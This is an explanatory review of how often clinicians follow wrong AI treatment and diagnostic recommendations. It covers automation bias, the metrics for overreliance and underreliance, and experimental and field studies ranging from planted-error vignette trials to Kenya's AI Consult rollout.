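# Clinician acceptance of AI treatment recommendations and the safeguards against accepting wrong ones

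## What counts as uncritical acceptance of an AI treatment recommendation?

A clinician accepts an AI treatment recommendation uncritically when they follow it without checking it enough to notice if it were wrong. These recommendations come from clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as which drug to avoid, how much fluid to give, or whether to change a dose. Hospitals and general practices have used simple forms of it for decades, and many newer forms use AI. The advice is sometimes wrong, and the clinician, who makes the final decision, is supposed to notice.

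That definition concerns whether the clinician checks the recommendation, regardless of the result. A doctor who accepts a correct dose without looking at it has accepted uncritically, even if the patient does well. A doctor who studies a wrong recommendation for ten minutes, then follows it because the patient's chart was misleading, has still checked it. Researchers can't observe a clinician's thinking directly, so they have to infer checking from patterns of decisions over many cases, and their conclusions depend a good deal on which pattern they count.

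### Three kinds of decision support

The oldest kind of system uses rules written by hand. Under a typical rule, the prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor prescribes the painkiller ibuprofen to a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, because taking both raises the risk of bleeding. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it and prescribing anyway.

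Other models derive their recommendations from patient records. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied one for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treating sepsis must keep deciding how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model learned from the records of 21,065 patients, divided into four-hour periods. For a new patient, it finds the 100 most similar periods, groups them by which of twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor the patient received, and recommends the combination with the lowest share of patients who died in hospital. The researchers estimated that, for 6,928 other patients, following the model would have been better on average than the original doctors' decisions. In cases that were complex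 by two of the study's four measures, that advantage was significantly smaller and the estimates leaned towards the doctors' decisions.

Large language models, the third kind, answer a typed question about a patient in prose, often with citations. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, tried several on a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet, who was taking diltiazem for her heart and furosemide to drain fluid. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from guidelines and other medical literature, recommended more furosemide. The physician who treated her had spotted a prescribing cascade, in which doctors mistake a drug's side effect for a symptom of disease and prescribe a second drug to treat it. Diltiazem was the likely cause of the swelling, so the physician stopped it and lowered the furosemide. This sort of error is hard to catch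 because giving more of a diuretic for swollen feet sounds sensible.

### Why treatment is harder to score than diagnosis

To show that a clinician followed wrong advice, one must first establish that the advice was wrong. This is often possible for a diagnosis, since a biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer. Choosing a treatment is part of what medical educators call management reasoning, which means weighing treatments, tests and follow-up against a patient's preferences and circumstances. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which reports a randomised trial, compares diagnosis to a classification task, often with a single right answer, and notes that management often has no single right answer.

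In the sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues asked five experienced critical care physicians to rate every available treatment, 14 to 16 per case, from most likely to harm to most likely to help. Depending on the case, one to four treatments received the top score, and at least three were rated somewhat likely to help. Doctors who then worked through the cases without AI chose, on average, nearly eight different treatments per case. A doctor who rejects a good recommendation may therefore have chosen an equally good treatment. Doctors also accept advice in part, for example by using the suggested fluid but changing the vasopressor, which a yes-or-no count of acceptance doesn't capture.

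A patient's outcome is limited evidence of whether the treatment decision was right. If a patient who received fluid dies, nobody learns whether the same patient would have lived on a vasopressor. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows that judging a treatment against the one the patient did not get usually requires strong assumptions that no data could test. With three treatments, the comparisons can form a cycle in which treatment 2 beats treatment 1, treatment 3 beats treatment 2, and treatment 1 beats treatment 3. After a long stay in intensive care, it is also hard to tell which of many decisions produced the outcome.

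Studies use an answer key to decide which AI recommendations are wrong, so any figure for how often clinicians follow wrong advice depends on how accurate the key is. The key may come from an expert panel, a clinical guideline or a drug's official label. Kaul and Khurshid argue that all of these are less reliable than they seem. Guidelines set generic standards and go out of date, and labels exist to limit what a manufacturer may claim in its marketing. Kaul and Khurshid describe a patient with repeated attacks of pancreatitis and a variant in the gene behind cystic fibrosis. The cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor resolved the pancreatitis, a use that its label does not cover. When they ran the case through an automated check based on the label, the check accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. A study that scored clinicians with that key would mark the successful prescription as a mistake.

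### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information, including one's own correct judgment. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka described several years of work with Kathleen Mosier on how people's vigilance changes when a machine helps them. Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

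Skitka distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from a machine, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In one experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated monitor that failed to flag six of 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The monitor also gave six false instructions, and the students using it followed almost four on average, even though gauges or a map that they knew to be accurate contradicted each one.

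A doctor who raises a patient's furosemide dose because OpenEvidence wrongly advised it makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if a doctor who has come to rely on interaction alerts prescribes ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin because no alert appeared. Omissions are harder to study by measuring acceptance because there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) includes a systematic review of automation bias in healthcare. The review pooled four experiments and found that people who received wrong advice made the corresponding error 26% more often than people who received none. This evidence predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review, raises the concern that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it found had not tested this directly.

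### What an acceptance rate hides

Two rates describe how a clinician handles advice that is sometimes wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct ones that the clinician rejects. Underreliance gets less attention, but it can also harm patients. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a Danish trial in which emergency dispatchers seem to have neglected a tool's cardiac-arrest alerts, although the tool recognised such calls better than they did.

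Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that tried to measure it, and they insist on distinguishing it from the agreement rate. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the AI's, whether or not either is right. It is the easiest measure for a hospital to compute because it requires only a log of recommendations and decisions.

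Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and two clinicians each accept or reject all of them.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Overreliance rate | 14/20 = 70% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Underreliance rate | 4/80 = 5% | 0/80 = 0% |

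Clinicians A and B look identical on the hospital's dashboard, but A accepts four more wrong treatments than B and also rejects four good ones. A third clinician who accepted nine in ten recommendations at random, without reading any, would on average accept 72 right and 18 wrong ones. This clinician would have the same 90% agreement rate and an overreliance rate of 90%.

Only 80 of the recommendations are right, so anyone who accepts 90 must accept at least ten wrong ones, which is the number B accepted. In general, if a clinician accepts a share *a* of the recommendations, the tool is right a share *p* of the time, and *a* is larger than *p*, then the overreliance rate is at least (*a* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Here that minimum is 0.1/0.2, or 50%, and the true rate could be anywhere from there to 100%. We cannot tell from an acceptance rate alone whether clinicians are careful, and we need to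 know how often the tool is right to calculate even the minimum.

A doctor's decision can also match an AI recommendation without the doctor having accepted it. The sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested matched the original doctors' choices on fluids 67.6% of the time and on vasopressors 90.5% of the time. Those doctors had never seen the model's recommendations, so they made any matching choices independently.

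### Counting the decisions that advice changed

The same coincidence inflates the overreliance rate, because a clinician who appears to follow wrong advice might have made the same mistake unaided. The four experiments that Goddard pooled allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. Participants who saw the wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%). Participants who never saw it made that error in 172 of 407 (42%), so most of the apparent following would probably have happened without the advice.

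A stricter measure avoids this problem by recording the clinician's unaided decision, showing the advice, and then recording the final decision. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used some version of this procedure, though nearly all of them recruited lay participants. The informative cases are those in which the first decision and the advice differ and only one is right.

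| First decision | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Advice overturned a correct judgment |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician held to a correct judgment |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Advice corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician rejected advice that would have helped |

Only the change in the top row should count as uncritical acceptance. Goddard calls this change a negative consultation and considers it the clearest measure of automation bias. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that one can infer nothing about reliance when the first decision already matches the advice, because a doctor who keeps the same answer may be deferring to the tool or ignoring it.

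Figures from this measure depend heavily on the denominator. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners worked through a total of 520 simulated prescribing cases, and wrong advice overturned a correct prescription in 5.2% of them, or about 27. But the advice was wrong in only 30% of the cases (156), and the rate among those was 17%. The doctors' first answers were right only about half the time, so wrong advice had a correct answer to overturn in roughly 79 cases, and it did so in about a third of those. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% for pathology experts estimating tumour cells, which also needs to be read against its denominator.

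Doses need a finer measure than right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the recommendation. It is the final answer minus the first answer, divided by the recommended answer minus the first. A doctor who plans 40 mg of furosemide, sees a recommendation of 80 mg and settles on 60 mg has a weight of advice of 20/40, or 0.5. This captures partial acceptance but not whether it was wise to move towards the recommendation.

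The strict measure of uncritical acceptance requires a record of what the doctor would have done without the tool. Ordinary practice rarely produces one, and asking doctors to record a decision before they see the advice may change how they respond to it. Strict measurements therefore come mostly from vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or simulated cases instead of treating patients.

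A safeguard against uncritical acceptance can change what the clinician sees or does before accepting a recommendation, or it can be a later review that looks for wrong recommendations that were accepted. European law has a version of each. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a condition of deploying diagnostic AI and also requires monitoring once a system is on the market.

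## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice in experiments?

Reported rates of following wrong advice range from 7% to about 50%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers planted the errors and counted the responses. Nearly all of these experiments use vignettes or sets of test images. Most concern diagnosis, but two of the larger ones had clinicians choose a treatment.

### Physicians who believed a false label

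Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with an invented drug that was supposedly still in development. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. The only information about each patient was a label, which the physicians believed came from an AI system, rating the patient's sensitivity to the drug as high or low. The physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient had recovered.

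The labels gave no useful information. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they carried. In the other, with 118 different physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug had been for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for the drug that worked (70 minus 20) and 0 for the one that didn't.

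| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: physicians' average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the false label harmed the patients whom the AI had labeled as unlikely to benefit. The average physician left 13 of those 30 patients untreated, compared with three of the other 30. At the drug's true success rate, that difference means about five fewer recoveries. When the drug had no effect, the physicians gave it to more than half of all patients and ended up believing that it worked.

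Physicians could have learned from the recovery data that the labels were wrong, but only by comparing, within each group of patients, the recovery rate of those who took the drug with the rate of those who didn't. The physicians' own choices determined how many patients took the drug and how many didn't, and those choices followed the labels.

At the average treatment rates, a physician gave the effective drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive, and about 19 of them recovered. The physician also gave it to about 17 of the 30 patients labeled as having low sensitivity, and about 12 of them recovered. Including the few who recovered untreated, there were roughly 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. A physician keeping a rough mental count would have seen the AI's prediction come true, although the difference came from treating more of the patients labeled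 highly sensitive. The recovery rate among treated patients was 70% in both groups, but the physician would have had to divide recoveries by patients treated to see that.

This explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, since about 21 of 30 patients recovered under either label. But about 16 patients labelled highly sensitive took the drug and then recovered, compared with about eight labelled lowly sensitive. When treatment and recovery are both common, they coincide often enough to look like cause and effect, which psychologists call a causal illusion. Observing untreated patients counters the illusion, but the average physician left only six or seven highly sensitive patients untreated. Vinas and colleagues also found that physicians who gave the useless drug more often rated it as more effective. The correlation was 0.57 for patients labelled lowly sensitive and 0.23 for the others,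 but this doesn't prove that the extra doses caused the higher ratings.

In the experiment with the effective drug, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of the AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. They rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, after seeing evidence against it from 60 patients.

Vinas and colleagues concede that their data can't fully settle whether the physicians made a mistake or deferred sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That is a fair defence of their first few decisions, but a weaker one of their ratings, in which they judged what the drug had done for patients they had just watched.

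The experiments also don't show how much the physicians' trust in the labels depended on the labels coming from an AI, because no group saw the same labels from a different source. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern when they ran the task on anonymous internet users without describing the labels as the work of an AI. So the physicians might have trusted the labels just as much if they had come from a hospital form.

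### A wrong antidepressant at the top of the list

An older study used a real disease and real drugs. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, in August 2019 for *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. Each clinician chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios built from five fictional patients. Five scenarios had no recommendation, eight had a good one and four had a bad one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented them as the output of machine learning.

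Five experts in psychiatric drugs scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The supposed AI showed a list of five drugs with the top one highlighted. To plant an error, the researchers replaced the top drug with one the experts had scored 0 and left the other four reasonable options in place. For example, one patient had heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which guidelines say should not be a preferred choice for such patients. The patient description included the heart disease, so a careful reader could catch the error.

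| | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without a recommendation | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with a right recommendation | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with a wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
| Clinicians across all scenarios with a recommendation | 0.356 |
| Always choosing the top recommendation | 0.667 |

Wrong recommendations lowered the clinicians' scores, and right ones did not raise them by a statistically significant amount. Overall, the clinicians did as well with the tool as without it, and much worse than if they had always followed it. Overreliance was not the only problem, since most of their losses came from ignoring good advice.

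Jacobs and colleagues did not report how often clinicians followed wrong recommendations, but it can be roughly estimated from the average scores they did report. A clinician who chose the wrong drug scored 0. If the clinicians who switched to it would otherwise have scored the usual 0.357, a fall to 0.299 means that wrong advice changed about one decision in six. Clinicians who described themselves as not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Greater familiarity also went with lower accuracy, so the clinicians who followed the tool less often were not choosing better drugs on their own.

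The clinicians also did not seem to notice when a wrong recommendation had misled them. Their confidence in their choices averaged 3.67 out of 5 without a recommendation, 3.65 with a right one and 3.62 with a wrong one. The lowest score in the study, 0.262, came when a wrong recommendation appeared with a short list of facts from the patient's history that had supposedly produced it.

The answer key may be unreliable. It was the consensus of five academics, all from the northeastern United States, and experienced prescribers working alone scored only 0.357 against it. Either most prescribers choose antidepressants badly or the experts were stricter than the evidence justifies. The low starting score also left less room for wrong advice to reduce it, because wrong advice can't ruin a choice that was already poor.

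### Trained physicians and a doctored chatbot

The best-known trial with a language model concerns diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference works, or both. Half of the physicians got the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

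Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which suggestions each participant had received. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings they listed for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. The group with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group whose suggestions contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

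The 14-point average loss probably understates the errors' effect on the cases that contained them, because it covers all six cases and only three had errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was around 28 points. That figure includes physicians who never looked at the model's suggestions.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A doctor who reads a specialist's mistaken letter will probably diagnose worse too, but that wouldn't be called automation bias. The term implies that people give advice special weight because a machine produced it, and the trial could not detect this. In *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's advance registration, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) planned to give both groups AI suggestions and to interpret a larger gap between the groups' scores as stronger automation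 bias. But wrong advice from any believable source would produce a gap.

A third group could distinguish between the two readings if its members received the same flawed suggestions, word for word, but were told they came from a human colleague. If this group did better than the physicians who believed the text came from ChatGPT, the difference would be due to the machine's authority. If it did equally badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right, at least for these cases.

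A fourth group, given no advice, would show how much of the 14-point gap was harm from bad advice, which the trial also left open. If physicians working alone would have scored 75%, good advice raised one group's score by about ten points and bad advice lowered the other's by only a point or two. If they would have scored 85% alone, good advice did nothing and bad advice caused the whole gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an American trial by Goh and colleagues that hints at harm. Doctors in that trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, so access to the model barely helped them. But they were different doctors working on different cases, and they had not taken a 20-hour course.

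Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared human and machine advisers on another task, interpreting chest X-rays. Physicians received advice that was sometimes wrong. Some believed it came from an AI, and others believed it came from a human expert. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent either way. Some physicians, including radiologists as well as doctors with less training in reading X-rays, followed wrong advice repeatedly.

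The evidence so far suggests that these experiments mostly measure how doctors respond to advice in general, not to AI in particular. Someone should still repeat the comparison with a chatbot, because its long, fluent answers may persuade doctors in ways that a brief note on an X-ray does not. The cause of a doctor's mistake matters for choosing a safeguard, even if it makes no difference to the patient. A reminder that AI makes mistakes can only reduce the errors that come from trusting machines.

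Twenty hours of instruction did not make the physicians in this trial immune to wrong advice. All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether physicians without it would have done worse. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an added prompt urging caution, with 72 physicians who had similar training.

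### Radiologists, pathologists, nurses and dermatologists

The most dramatic results come from a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* treats as the clearest experimental estimate. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed new AI product suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is between correct and wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice.

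All of these studies planted wrong suggestions. A 2026 eye-tracking study in the same review looked at errors of omission instead. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately chose a test set with many errors, but the size of the fall suggests that an AI's failure to flag a cancer can mislead readers as much as a wrong suggestion.

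Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI and the errors it made naturally. Some genetic tests on a tissue sample are dependable only if enough of its cells are tumour cells, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye. The 28 experts in the study did this for 20 images on their own, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimate in view. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 7% of the assisted judgments (about 39 of 560), an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

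Reversals are the strict measure of automation bias, but some of the 39 may be ordinary inconsistency that happened to agree with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later without any help, and pathologists are known to disagree a good deal on this task. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI than without it, even though roughly half of its detections contained substantial errors. When the researchers imposed a time limit, reversals became no more frequent, but the wrong answers were further from the true value.

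At the other end of the range, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* that participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). In this pilot study, 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel each accepted or rejected an AI's diagnosis and recommendation in 21 short cases. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants also failed to accept 112 of 680 right recommendations (16%), but this includes cases where they recorded no decision within the 45-second limit. Without those, they rejected 13% of the right recommendations.

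These participants could tell good advice from bad to some degree. They accepted 84% of the right recommendations, and on a seven-point scale they trusted the wrong ones about 0.8 points less. But they rejected the wrong ones less often than their lower trust would suggest. Feedback didn't visibly make them stricter. After every case the screen showed whether the AI had been right, and participants won or lost ten points. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. The acceptance rate across the other ten wrong recommendations was 51%. The cases differed, so this doesn't prove that acceptance rose. But these participants had far plainer evidence of the AI's errors than the physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome did, and they still accepted many wrong recommendations.

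Some groups of clinicians are less trusting. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions. The study measured separately how often dermatologists who were initially wrong adopted right advice and how often those who were initially right rejected wrong advice. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but they relied little on the AI overall and mostly kept to their own judgment. This protects patients from the AI's mistakes but leaves more of the dermatologists' own mistakes uncorrected.

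### Why the rates differ

| Study | Participants | How much of the advice was wrong | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | Labels carried no information | Treated 89% vs 56% of patients (effective drug) and 78% vs 37% (useless drug), according to label |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists | 4 of 12 recommendations | Score fell from 0.357 to 0.299 |
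| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Score 14 points lower than with error-free advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | A real AI with frequent errors | Overturned a right answer in 7% of all assisted judgments |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 recommendations | Accepted 50% of wrong advice |

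The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. The 7% from pathology is a share of all assisted judgments, including those where the AI was right, whereas the 50% from the nurse-dominant pilot is a share of wrong recommendations only. Dividing the pilot's 374 acceptances of wrong recommendations by all 1,428 decisions gives 26%. Much of the remaining difference has to do with whether clinicians decided before seeing the AI's advice. The pathologists did, but nobody knows what the pilot's participants would have decided alone, so the 50% may include mistakes they would have made without the AI.

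Researchers plant many errors because studying rare ones would require very large samples, but a tool that is wrong in 30% or 50% of cases gives participants good reason to be suspicious. Hospitals would be unlikely to keep such a tool. A clinician whose tool has been right 49 times in a row may stop checking, and so be more likely to follow the fiftieth recommendation when it is wrong. Clinicians could then follow a larger share of wrong recommendations than in the experiments but make far fewer harmful decisions. For example, clinicians who follow half the errors of a tool that is wrong 30% of the time make 15 wrong decisions per 100 cases, while those who follow 90% of the errors of a tool that is wrong 2% of the time make fewer than two.

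Participants can become suspicious of a tool only if they can learn how accurate it is, and the studies also differ in whether they allow this. Jacobs and colleagues presented each recommendation as the work of a different model so that clinicians would form no general view of its accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues instead started with ten correct suggestions. This gave the mammogram readers some reason to believe the eleventh, which may partly explain why the mammography figures are so bad.

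The experiments are hardest to compare on how obvious the errors were, because each team wrote its own. A clinician who checks can easily catch an antidepressant that is unsafe with a heart condition listed on the same page. Categorizing a mammogram takes judgment, and a radiologist who doubts the suggested category has nothing to look up. Participants could not check the Lyndsay syndrome labels until enough patients had recovered or failed to. In an exploratory analysis of the nurse-dominant pilot, participants' trust distinguished less well between right and wrong advice on cases they found harder to diagnose. This would be a problem for clinical use if it held up, since clinicians have most reason to consult a tool on hard cases.

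Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The pathologists with more years in the field relied less on the AI. The dermatologists were judging the kind of image they specialise in, which may explain their independence. By contrast, the physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome showed the same pattern as the internet users in the earlier study. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of it to draw on and had to use the reasoning they share with everyone else.

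The participants also had little at stake. They were deciding about fictional patients or archived images, for rewards such as a $20 gift card or points on a screen. Doctors may well be more careful with real patients, but they also have other patients waiting, and in the pathology experiment people relied on the AI more when time was short.

### What vignettes cannot show

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from static text vignettes or structured tasks rather than real-time consultations. A vignette gives the clinician a finished summary. In a consultation, the doctor can ask another question, examine the patient again, order a test or wait until the next day, and any of these may reveal that the advice was wrong. The patient may also object, or a pharmacist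 may query the prescription. But a vignette can also make wrong advice easier to spot, because someone has already selected the relevant facts and put the one that contradicts the AI on the page. In a real record, that fact may be in an old letter that nobody opens.

Participants in an experiment also know that someone will score their answers. Some will suspect a trick in the AI's suggestion and look for it, while others will assume that the researchers wouldn't show them wrong advice. Most of the studies here recruited volunteers, often online, and several could not verify that participants who said they were doctors or nurses really were.

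For these reasons, the experiments show that clinicians, including experienced and trained ones, can be misled, but not how often this happens in patient care. The little evidence from real practice is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians had a chatbot's help with real patients. A statistical classifier could not tell their clinical notes from those of physicians who worked without the chatbot, so they were evidently not copying its output wholesale. But the trial had no planted errors, and the comparison would have missed a physician who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion.

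*Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which automated readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

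## Why do clinicians accept some advice and reject other advice, and what happens in routine care?

Clinicians accept or reject advice for several reasons besides its quality. They tend to ignore it when they already feel sure of the answer, when they have already told the patient the plan, or when the same software has repeatedly interrupted them with unimportant alerts. Fear of a lawsuit can make them more likely to follow it. Whether a machine or a colleague wrote the advice seems to matter less. In routine care, clinicians ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice, although most of the evidence comes from one group of clinics in Kenya.

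### Advice from a machine and from a colleague

A randomised study of internal medicine faculty tested whether physicians treat consultation advice differently when they think an AI wrote it. According to a news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), they rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a human had written them.

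This fits the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, and it supports the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that any believable advice can mislead doctors. But an adoption rate, like an agreement rate, counts right and wrong advice together. Trusting the two sources equally makes sense only if they are equally reliable.

Physicians who see good AI advice often use only some of it. Goh's group has run several randomised trials on this. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues) examined how physicians modify their decisions with AI assistance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* that, in two other trials by Goh's group, AI assistance did not necessarily improve diagnostic reasoning, and it raised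 management scores but added time per case. Wang, Huang and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment.

In that experiment, 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for 40 difficult lung cancer cases. Each physician planned three cases alone, three with a searchable reference and three with an AI system that laid out the options and when each made sense. A panel of senior doctors had listed what a good plan for each case should contain, and plans were scored from 0 to 100 on how well they covered it. Physicians averaged 53 points alone, 61 with the reference and 66 with the AI.

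Plans that the AI wrote itself, in the same format, scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help and 32 points higher than the unaided plans. The physicians who had its help therefore achieved about 40% of the improvement seen in the AI's own plans. However, AI models did the scoring and may favour AI-written text, and nine of the researchers work for the company that makes the system. Wang and colleagues also didn't record which suggestions each physician read, adopted or rejected, so the other 60% could be due to disagreement, haste or physicians leaving out things they already knew.

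### Confidence, experience and time

The best account of why clinicians skip advice comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe after about three years of training. In early 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clicking it sent the notes for the current visit, without the patient's name, to one of OpenAI's language models, which returned comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

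Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, tracked use of the button across 258,106 visits and drew on interviews and group discussions with 42 staff. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some clinicians used it for most tasks, while others used it only for complex or ambiguous cases. When a case looked familiar, they might not use it at all.

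Giving advice only when clinicians request it may save time, but it relies on them knowing when they need help. A second opinion would do the most good for a patient whose illness looks familiar but isn't, and that patient's clinician has no reason to request one. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommend that developers find alternatives to this design.

More training doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment with simulated patients and G-AMIE, a Google system. Nurse practitioners and physician associates with the system's help appeared to do better than more highly trained primary care physicians. Agweyu and colleagues attribute this largely to the physicians' greater but unwarranted confidence. The experienced radiologists and pathologists in the previous section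 resisted more wrong advice than their juniors, but the same independence is harmful when it leads clinicians to reject correct advice.

Clinicians also judge a tool by its basic mistakes. AI Consult sometimes recommended drugs that Kenyan pharmacies don't stock, departed from the national protocol for treating dehydration, and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Staff said these answers worried them. A clinician who catches the cough syrup error might ignore the tool's next comment, even if it concerns something harder to check. The interviews can't show how often that happened.

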